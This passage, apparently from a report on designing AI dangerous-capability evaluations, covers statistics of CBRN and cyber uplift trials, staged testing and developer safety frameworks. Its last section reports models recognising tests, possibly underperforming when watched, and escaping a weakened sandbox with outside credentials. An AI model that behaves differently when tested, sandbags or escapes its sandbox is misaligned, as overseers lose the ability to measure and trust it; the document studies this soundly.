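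Some trials measure a model's help by grading written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which participants planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned with the model and another without it, while a third planned without it and then used it to revise the plan on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The study found material uplift only for radiological attacks. No group revised its plan without the model, so some of the third group's improvement could have come from the extra day's work.

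Uplift trials also have problems that are less common in drug trials. Participants know whether they have the model, so researchers can blind only the graders. People in the control group may also secretly use AI. If a share c of them do so and get the full benefit, the measured uplift shrinks to 1 − c of its true size, and the trial needs about 1/(1 − c)² times as many participants, or 1.56 times as many if c is 20%.

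Participants with access to the model may also use it ineffectively. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that they may not realise they can upload photographs of their experiments for advice. Training helps participants use the model better. A trial of the worst case may also need a model with its safeguards removed, since a determined attacker might get past them.

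### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of novices doing laboratory biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, they randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 77 had access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

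The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants measured small volumes with a pipette, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used a model. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

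| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Difference in points (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
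| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if the models made no difference. Only four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks, so the main result showed no significant difference. The individual tasks showed no significant differences either.

The evidence that models helped is strongest for cell culture. Participants with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table, because having a model could have affected who kept attending.

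Models may also have helped people get further without helping them finish. A larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the chat records, the models gave useful instructions for cell culture but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly, which may explain why the benefit varied. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

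### What the trial could have missed

Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Experts and forecasters surveyed separately expected 12% without models and 27% with them, and at those rates the same power would have required about 115 people per group. The actual rate without models was only 6.6%.

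At that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a 12.3% success rate) and 73% power to detect a tripling (17.4%). To detect a doubling of the success rate itself with 90% power, the trial would have needed about 350 people per group.

The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times its original level. The largest compatible increase is 6.9 percentage points, which would roughly double the number of people who could complete the work.

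Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. This is some evidence of modest uplift, but it depends on assuming that the effects on different tasks are related.

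### Choosing tasks that leave room for improvement

The power of a trial depends heavily on how often people succeed without the model. Suppose that the model doubles a person's odds of success, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The earlier formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of people needed for 80% power, with a two-sided false-alarm limit of 5%:

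| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | about 2,400 |
| 5% | 9.5% | about 510 |
| 20% | 33.3% | about 170 |
| 40% | 57.1% | about 130 |
| 80% | 88.9% | about 260 |
| 95% | 97.4% | about 960 |

A trial is most efficient when perhaps 20% to 60% of people succeed unaided. If almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds, a given change in the odds of success barely changes the number of successes. A trial with a very hard task can still detect a large effect from the model. For example, about 70 people per group would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 0% to 10%.

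Replacing a hard task with an easier one increases a trial's statistical power but may leave out the step that stops most novices from carrying out an attack. A task that 40% of novices can do unaided, for example, is probably not that step. Researchers can instead keep the hard task and score its stages, allow more time, or start some participants partway through. They should run a pilot under the trial's real conditions to estimate success rates, because a pilot that overestimates them leads to a trial that is too small.

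### Whom to recruit

Enrichment in an uplift trial means recruiting the people expected to gain most. People with no background may fail even with a model's help, and experts may not need it. Gupta and colleagues set a maximum level of knowledge for each type of weapon, and a minimum for every type except nuclear. For biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but could not have completed a degree in the field. If only a quarter of potential participants would benefit, a trial without enrichment could need up to 16 times as many people, based on the clinical ratio described earlier.

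Enrichment is risky because researchers don't know who gains most. Novices have more to learn, but Hong and colleagues point out that they may not notice a model's mistakes or know what to ask next. A trial restricted to novices also can't show how much a model helps a trained biologist, who may be closer to succeeding.

A stratified trial recruits people at several skill levels and randomises separately within each level. This balances the groups and gives an uplift estimate for each level. But with two levels of equal size, each estimate uses half the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference between the levels as large as the average uplift therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average uplift.

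A cybersecurity trial shows how uncertain such comparisons can be. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND, a research organisation, tested 157 people of different skill levels for the UK's AI Security Institute. Half had access to models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. If there were as many novices as technical participants, and success rates were between 20% and 50%, the 13-point gap between these gains would have a standard error of 13 to 16 points, so it is weak evidence that novices gain more.

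Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most uplift estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions in each attack, which suggests that the models mainly helped them get started. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either. It also compares only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. Half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, so the trial measured help from models with their safeguards on.

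Broad recruitment suits questions about all users. It is a poor way to measure how much a model helps attackers unless researchers also analyse the relevant skill levels separately, because a large gain in a small group may barely change the average.

### Answers on a screen and work at a bench

What a trial measures can matter more than who takes part. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four test sets that experts had taken.

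The available models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the laboratory trial also used. The same generation of models therefore gave a large uplift on written and computer-based problems but no significant uplift on the complete laboratory workflow. The computer-based problems mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, which the models could supply directly. In the laboratory, participants also had to keep samples sterile and recognise when cells looked unhealthy.

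The interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the computer-based effect. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, while the other 47 did programming tasks, usually one each. The ten alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in their ability, but ten people can't represent novices in general.

### Proposed standards

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring harmful uplift as the ratio (U) of performance with the model to performance without it. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a U of 5. Many earlier studies were far too small for this, including an Anthropic study in their review that had only eight people in each group.

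Whether a trial meets the proposed standard depends heavily on the value chosen for U, the smallest effect it must be able to detect. At the 6.6% success rate in the laboratory trial, a U of 5 would mean 33% success with the models. The trial had roughly 99% power to detect that effect, so it met the standard for a U of 5, but it had little power to detect a doubling. A developer that chose a U of 5 would therefore accept a high risk of missing smaller effects, including a doubling of the number of people who could complete the work.

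U is infinite when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has created a new capability, but in a small trial it can happen by chance. If 1% of people succeed whether or not they have the model, then in a trial with 76 controls and 77 people with access, there is about a 25% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds and at least one person with access does.

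They also recommend equivalence testing before anyone claims that a model gives no meaningful uplift. An ordinary test checks whether the data are incompatible with no effect, so a small trial can miss a real effect because it has little power. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the largest effect they would consider unimportant and check whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. A safety claim mainly needs the test that can rule out a large increase, as in a noninferiority trial.

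At the 5% level, this test rules out ratios above about 2.2 in the laboratory trial. The data would therefore support ruling out a tripling of the success rate, but not a doubling. If models had no effect, a trial would need about 365 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. These figures are only illustrative, because Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an increase.

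*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 broader recommendations. Researchers should register one main outcome in advance, measure participants' AI skills and subject knowledge, and then randomise within levels of each. They should monitor who actually uses AI but base the main analysis on the assigned groups, check for tasks that are too easy or too hard, and test whether different graders agree. Nobody has yet tested whether following the full set improves trials.

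*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the emphasis on statistical power and argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, partly because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The chat records about DNA assembly show that such description is valuable. But developers attach safeguards to capability thresholds, and deciding whether a model has crossed one requires an estimate and its uncertainty, which a trial can provide along with the description.

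### How strictly to correct for multiple tests

Testing more outcomes in a trial raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model has no effect on any of five independent outcomes, testing each at the 5% significance level gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 1% for each of the five outcomes. This reduces the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect.

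The two proposed standards conflict on how strictly to guard against false positives. Vaccaro and colleagues want P values corrected leniently because missing a catastrophic risk is worse than a false alarm, and they ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected values. Under the 33 guidelines, new causal claims should have P values below 0.005, because early false positives could mislead a young field. With 80% power and two-sided tests, a threshold of 0.005 requires 1.7 times as many participants as a threshold of 0.05.

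Whether a missed effect or a false alarm is worse depends on the decision the trial informs. Suppose a trial has 80% power for each of five outcomes, using one-sided tests at 5%, and there is a 10% chance that the model substantially improves exactly one outcome and a 90% chance that it improves none. The Bonferroni correction raises the chance of missing a real effect from 20% to 44%. Leaving out the correction is then better if a miss is at least about seven times as bad as a false alarm. For help with a mass-casualty weapon, a miss could easily be that much worse.

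Not correcting for multiple comparisons is harder to defend when a trial measures many outcomes. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and developers may stop taking alarms seriously. Researchers should choose a few outcomes in advance and treat an uncorrected positive result as a reason to investigate. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish preliminary signals from confirmed findings.

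Repeating a trial with new participants can keep false alarms rare while still detecting most real effects. In the five-outcome example, retesting only the outcomes that raised an alarm, again at 5%, would cut the overall chance of a false alarm to about 1%. If the second trial had 95% power, the two trials together would detect a real effect 76% of the time, compared with 56% for a single corrected trial. The developer could apply temporary safeguards while waiting for the second result.

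### When newer models overtake a trial

Researchers need months to recruit people, run the sessions and grade the work, and developers release new models in the meantime. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the trial, and participants got access to them. This was realistic, but the trial then measured the effect of a changing set of models. The 33 guidelines favour keeping the version fixed, which makes the effect easier to interpret, but the model goes out of date sooner.

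RAND's cybersecurity trial became outdated even faster. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and RAND published the results in May. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a retest of the same challenges with Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer. Using models available in April, it solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions and only occasionally had to deal with a stalled process. Human participants had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours, even with help from 2025 chatbots.

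The retest had no new participants or control group, so it did not measure uplift directly. But the original trial had shown how rarely people succeeded without AI. If a tool can complete an attack with almost no skilled help, a null result from testing an older chatbot is no longer a reason to think novices can't carry out the attack.

A positive result usually stays relevant for longer than a null one. If an older model gave substantial help, a more capable successor with similar safeguards will probably help at least as much. A null result applies mainly to the models, users and tools in the trial, so it doesn't set an upper limit on how much later models could help.

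Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using old trials to fit a regression that predicts uplift, U, from a model's benchmark scores, then running a new human trial when the prediction crosses a threshold. There is not yet enough comparable evidence to do this reliably, because the nine earlier evaluations in their review used different tasks and scoring methods, and only one had public data. The contrast between the computer-based and laboratory results also suggests that each kind of task would need its own regression.

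For computer-based attacks, evaluators can run new models on the original tasks at little cost, as RAND did. For laboratory work, they can test new models on the points where older models gave bad advice, such as the choice of DNA sequences and materials. If a new model gets these right, a null result caused by the older models' mistakes is a poor guide to the new model's uplift, and a new trial with people is worth running.

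## Choosing and combining designs within a budget

The question that an evaluation has to answer usually points to one design, although each choice has an exception.

| Question | Usual design | Reason | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model do it at all? | Enriched subset with full elicitation | One verified success is enough, and hazard-prone tasks are likelier to produce it | If nobody knows where the hazard lies, search a broad sample |
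| Has the model improved on hazard-prone tasks, or passed a threshold for them? | Enriched subset, with every model attempting the same tasks | Ordinary tasks add cost and noise | If the model may also have improved on ordinary tasks, use a stratified test set |
| How often does hazardous success occur across the task population? | Broad sample, or a stratified test set if successes are rare | Both represent the whole population | If labelling costs more than the tests it saves, keep to a broad sample |
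| How much does the model help people? | Uplift trial | A model's own score doesn't show what people achieve with it | If the model needs almost no human help, test it alone |

An evaluator who wants to clear a model also has to test marker-negative tasks. The exception for uplift trials already applies to some computer-based attacks, such as those in RAND's retest with an AI agent.

### A cost model

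An evaluator pays once to find and label tasks, then pays again to run and grade the tests on each model. If K is the number of candidate tasks, c_L the price of labelling one, M the number of models, n the number of tests per model and c_T the price of running and grading a test, the total is

K × c_L + M × n × c_T.

Suppose, for illustration, that labelling a candidate costs $5 and running a test costs $50. The broad comparison in the running example, scored on hazardous successes, takes about 9,500 tests per model, or $475,000. The enriched comparison with the imperfect marker takes about 310 tests per model, or $15,500. Because the marker flags only 3.56% of tasks, the evaluator also has to label about 8,700 candidates to find those 310, at a one-off cost of about $44,000.

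Experts could check the flagged tasks and remove the harmless ones. If each check costs $100, the one-off cost rises to about $63,000, but each model then needs only 118 tests, which cost $5,900.

| Models tested | Broad sample | Enriched, imperfect marker | Enriched, with expert checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $950,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 5 | $2,375,000 | $121,000 | $93,000 |
| 10 | $4,750,000 | $199,000 | $122,000 |

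Expert checks therefore pay for themselves from the third model onward. They also prevent the diluted scores that can lead to a false clearance. Even without expert checks, a broad comparison of two models would be cheaper only if labelling cost more than about $105 per candidate.

The prices for the enriched tests do not include any check on unflagged tasks. The audit of about 1,340 unflagged tasks described earlier would cost $67,000, more than four times the price of the enriched test with the imperfect marker. The test and audit together would cost $82,500 per model, still less than a fifth of the price of the broad sample.

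Labelling costs can cancel the saving from stratification when the evaluator wants only the overall rate for a single model. To find 500 hazard-prone tasks for a stratified test set with equal allocation, the evaluator must label 25,000 candidates, even with a perfect marker. Labelling and testing then cost $175,000, while an equally precise random sample costs $166,000. Testing a second model on the stratified set costs only another $50,000. Neyman allocation needs fewer hazard-prone tasks and costs about $107,000 for the first model, half as much as a random sample that matches its precision, but the evaluator has to know roughly what the success rates are beforehand.

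### What reuse saves and risks

A clinical trial has to screen new patients for each new drug, whereas an evaluator can give the same labelled tasks to every later model. Reuse has drawbacks, because tasks leak into training data and developers may tune their models to a familiar test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built its newer version of ExploitBench, which contains only 20 flaws, because it was concerned about leaks. A set that small gives a rough measure, because each flaw is worth five percentage points and a model that failed on all 20 could still have a true success rate of 14%.

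If an evaluator has to replace a fifth of the tasks for each new model, labelling becomes a recurring cost. In the example with the imperfect marker, labelling would add about $8,800 per model, raising the cost from $15,500 to $24,300.

Reusing a test set also carries any chance imbalance in the original draw into every model's score. If the draw contained too many tasks of one kind, comparisons between models are less distorted than estimates of a rate, but they still favour models that are good at that kind of task.

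### Real prices

Tasks can be the most expensive part of a test. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that a company had asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a cybersecurity benchmark based on serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, with foreign governments bidding against the firm. At those prices, 118 tasks would cost $5.9 million to $11.8 million. When tasks are this expensive, an evaluator should repeat each one more times. At $50 per attempt, the earlier formula gives 47 to 66 attempts per task as the most efficient number.

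Running an attempt can be cheap (RAND's retest cost under $20), but safety precautions raise the cost for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation a model uses to produce its output. The company requires this monitoring for all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

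Evaluators rarely publish what they pay for expert grading or human baselines, but the hours involved give a rough idea of the cost. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues offered participants a total of nearly 24,000 hours of sessions. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, the participants' time alone would cost up to $480,000, about as much as testing one model on the broad sample.

Time can limit testing more than money does. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and testers often share one connection that limits how many requests they can send. If the limit allowed 200 tests a day, the broad sample would take almost seven weeks, while the enriched sample would take two days.

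### Staged designs and false clearance

An evaluator can save money by running a cheap automated screen first, a larger enriched test only on models that the screen flags, and expert assessments and uplift trials only on models that the enriched test also flags. But if passing the screen is enough to clear a model, a hazardous model that the screen misses will never be given the better tests.

Suppose the screen has 40 hazard-prone tasks that experts have checked, and that an acceptable model succeeds on 15% of such tasks and a hazardous model on 30%. These are the rates of the older and newer models in the running example.

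| Successes needed for an alert | Hazardous model wrongly cleared | Acceptable model sent to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 40 | 2% | 39% |
| 10 of 40 | 20% | 7% |
| 12 of 40 | 44% | 1% |

The screen's alert threshold has to be well below the 30% success rate that would cause concern. If the threshold were 12 successes out of 40, the screen would miss a model with a true success rate of 30% almost half the time.

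The lower threshold costs more because more acceptable models go on to later stages. Suppose one model in ten is hazardous, and the later stages cost $100,000 per model and detect 90% of the hazardous models that reach them. Lowering the threshold from ten successes to seven then adds about $31,000 to the average cost of testing a model. It prevents about 1.5 false clearances per 100 models tested, so preventing each one costs roughly $2 million.

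OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a false clearance had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to $200 billion in damage, preventing it would be worth $2 million.

When any stage can clear a model, each added stage increases the chance of missing a hazardous one. Three independent stages, each with 90% power, together detect only 73% of hazardous models. Whether or not the stages are independent, the overall chance of a miss is at most the sum of the chances at each stage. An evaluator who accepts a 10% chance of false clearance could therefore allow 2% at the screen, 3% at the enriched test and 5% at the final stage.

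The overall false-alarm rate, by contrast, can't exceed the lowest rate at any stage, because a model has to trigger an alert at every stage before the developer restricts it. A Bonferroni correction across the stages would therefore be a mistake, since it isn't needed to control false alarms and would make misses more likely. The correction makes more sense when an alert on any one of several tests is enough to restrict the model.

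Later stages may miss the same capabilities as the screen, for example if the same marker is used to select tasks at every stage or if the model underperforms whenever it recognises a test. The evaluator can run a positive control to check that the screen raises an alert. The evaluator can also send a random share of cleared models to the next stage, although a developer tests too few models to measure the miss rate precisely this way.

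### Changing the sample partway through

Some medical trials begin with both marker-positive and marker-negative patients, then use early results to decide whether to continue with both. Parashar, Bowden and colleagues (2016), in *An optimal stratified Simon two‐stage design*, examine one such plan for small cancer trials, which Jones and Holmgren proposed in 2007. In their main example, a response rate of 3% would make the drug useless, while the target rates are 10% for marker-negative patients and 15% for marker-positive ones. The trial proceeds as follows:

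- Researchers first treat 34 marker-negative and 14 marker-positive patients.
- If at least two marker-negative patients respond, the trial continues with both groups, up to totals of 53 and 27.
- If fewer than two respond but at least one marker-positive patient does, the trial drops the marker-negative group and continues to 50 marker-positive patients.
- If neither group reaches its minimum, the trial stops.

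At the end of the trial, researchers conclude that the drug works for everyone if at least four of the 53 marker-negative patients responded. Otherwise, they can conclude that it works only for marker-positive patients if at least four of those 27 patients responded, or at least five of 50 if the trial dropped the marker-negative group.

Both conclusions share one allowance for error. If the drug is useless, there is a 6.7% chance of wrongly concluding that it works for everyone and a 1.2% chance of wrongly concluding that it works only for marker-positive patients. These add up to a familywise error rate (the chance of at least one false claim) of 7.9%.

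Power can't be added in the same way. Jones and Holmgren reported 93% power by adding the probabilities of the two conclusions, but they had calculated each one under a different assumption about how well the drug worked. Parashar and colleagues also found that the formulas ignored the dependence between the stages. They calculated 75.5% power if the drug works for everyone and 72% if it works only for marker-positive patients, and took the lower figure as the design's power.

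Adaptive designs can still reduce the number of patients needed. This design needs an average of 66 patients instead of 75 for two separate trials if the drug is useless, and about 80 instead of 128 if it reaches both target rates. *Adaptive enrichment in biomarker-stratified clinical trial design* (Parashar, Bowden and colleagues, 2013) reports that a corrected version, which minimises the expected number of patients, needed 38% fewer than two separate trials.

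The rule for dropping the marker-negative group would be dangerous in a hazard evaluation. If a model succeeded on 1% of marker-negative tasks, a sample of 34 would yield fewer than two successes 95% of the time, so the evaluator would usually drop the group. A 1% response rate is too low to justify a cancer drug, but if marker-negative tasks made up 98% of the population and the model succeeded on 30% of the rest, the dropped group would account for 62% of the hazardous successes.

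An evaluator can reverse the rule so that early results expand the test instead. For example, they could start with 118 checked hazard-prone tasks and 300 unflagged ones, and add 1,000 unflagged tasks if any of the 300 produces a hazardous success. At a success rate of 1% on unflagged tasks, the test would expand 95% of the time. For the newer model and the imperfect marker in the running example, it would expand about half the time. At $50 per task, the average cost would then be about $45,000 per model, compared with $71,000 for always running all the tasks.

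### Why the rules must come first

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2010 definition of an adaptive trial covers only changes that researchers have planned in advance, as Antoniou, Jorgensen and Kolamunnage-Dona (2016) report in *Biomarker-Guided Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III*. Unplanned changes can lead an evaluator to clear a model that has the hazardous capability. Suppose an evaluator clears a model if it fails all 300 tasks in a test. A model with a 1% success rate has a 5% chance of being cleared. If the evaluator finds fault with the tasks whenever the model is not cleared, and draws 300 new ones, the chance that the model is cleared within three rounds is 14%.

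The evaluator should therefore record which early results will trigger a change, what the change will be and how the final analysis will combine the stages. Successes from an early stage have to count even if the evaluator later replaces the tasks, because those successes may be the only evidence that a model has the capability.

Antoniou and colleagues reviewed 107 papers and identified eight main adaptive designs for trials with biomarkers. One of these designs narrows enrolment partway through the trial. Critics point out that this can bias the estimated effect and leaves little information about the excluded patients. The design also assumes complete confidence in the marker.

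Researchers who have no marker at the start can use a different design, in which they develop a marker on some of the patients and test it on the others. This avoids the false alarms that come from testing a marker on the data that produced it. An evaluator could likewise use half of the results to learn which tasks are hazard-prone, then compare the models on the other half. The comparison would have less power because it would use only half of the tasks.

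Adaptive trials need quick results, so they suit model evaluation better than medicine. An evaluator may have the first stage's results within hours, while cancer researchers may wait months. Uplift trials with people have the same delay as medical trials.

### How developers stage their tests

OpenAI's published process closely resembles a screen followed by a fuller assessment. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated tests of abilities that stand in for the hazardous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a preset score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations.

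If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action, so the screen can end the process. OpenAI wants tests with few false alarms and few misses but sets no figure for either. It reduces the risk of misses by testing versions of the model that rarely refuse and by treating the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also plans periodic deep dives to check the automated tests.

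The framework has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has, which is how a sensitive screen should work. The company also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

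Astra's cybersecurity assessment shows the process in use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out a Critical capability. It tightened its safeguards without waiting for testing to finish. Experts then had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical threshold.

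Anthropic has moved away from fixed test stages. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive assessment and then a decision about the model's capability. The current version (2026) still defines capability thresholds, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. But Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report with its evidence and reasoning every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

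A score fixed in advance lets outsiders check the decision and makes an alarming result harder to explain away, but it becomes useless once the test leaks or saturates. Anthropic's approach lets the company turn to better evidence when that happens, although nobody can calculate the chance of false clearance until the decision rule exists. A developer could keep most of the flexibility by fixing the tests and alert thresholds shortly before testing each model.

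Google DeepMind uses both early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold, and broader assessments of the model. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* organises these around Critical Capability Levels. An April 2026 update to the framework's announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these lower levels trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but not yet critical.

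Smaller developers can start with even cheaper tests. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from the independent evaluation organisation METR, begins with low-cost preliminary evaluations. It sets thresholds for general capability and early signs of hazard before it sets any for hazardous capabilities.

### Tests for the next model and tests for later ones

An evaluator also has to divide the budget between abilities that the next model might have and more severe ones that may be several models away. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and give the tests at each level u a detection rate r(u). The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test reveals. If a model's true level is y and the danger threshold is y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

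exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from y* to y. Tests above the model's true level always fail, so they can't help.

In one of their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a low but constant detection rate, the tests have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing by the time a model reaches level 10. If testing nearly stops above level 6, that chance rises to about 40%. Moving the threshold to a level where there is little testing raises it above 80%.

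The same formula can compare ways of spending a fixed testing budget. For example, a budget might allow a detection rate of 2.5 over one level or 0.5 over each of five levels.

| Levels tested | Chance of missing a model at level 6 | Chance of missing a model at level 10 | Highest level the tests can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 8% | 8% | 6 |
| 5 to 10 | 61% | 8% | 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 100% | 8% | 10 |

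Concentrating tests on the level just above the threshold detects the crossing soonest, but the evaluator can't tell a model at level 6 from one at level 10. That distinction matters if the more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend balancing tests near the current frontier with tests for more severe abilities. They find that testing only near the frontier makes evaluators underestimate danger by a growing amount, while testing only for a distant threshold hides the trend toward it. Starting late makes both problems worse, because the evaluator has to build more tests in less time.

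The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise false alarms and that all dangers fit on one scale, and they found it too difficult to infer detection rates from real evaluations. Their advice still applies to test sets such as FrontierCyber, which has only seven challenges in its hardest group. An evaluator who expects a later model to solve challenges this hard should commission more of them now, since experts may need months to write and check them.

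## Checking and reporting the result

Even with good sampling, a score can be misleading if the model deliberately underperformed, if its tools were poor, or if 300 results all came from only 20 software flaws. An evaluator should check for these problems before anyone uses the result.

### Did the model recognise the test?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show models recognising tests more often. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks this during the training of o3, a model the company released in 2025. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as intended. During one stretch of training meant to improve o3's abilities, the share of these tests in which its written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks.

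Filtering the training data may not prevent models from becoming aware that they are being evaluated. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers removed the early training examples that showed this awareness, but it still rose during a very short training run. Hobbhahn expects the same at any company that trains modern models by reinforcement learning.

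*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), reports newer figures from Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. The audit scored Claude Mythos 5.2 as evaluation-aware in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts as evaluation-aware if it scores at least 6, which means that the readings connect the awareness to a choice the model made.

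These percentages aren't comparable with o3's, which count only what the model wrote down. A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that one of Anthropic's Mythos models behaved as if it knew about a test, but its reasoning showed no sign of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says awareness may be more common than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned behaviour.

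How often a model suspects it is being tested matters less than how much that awareness changes its score. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Such an estimate would help in interpreting one of Anthropic's own results. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 also voices suspicion of tests more often, so some of the drop could reflect better behaviour under observation. But Opus 5.5 was about as aware as Mythos 5.1 in the audit and had a rate of only 3.3%, so awareness probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

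### Deliberate underperformance

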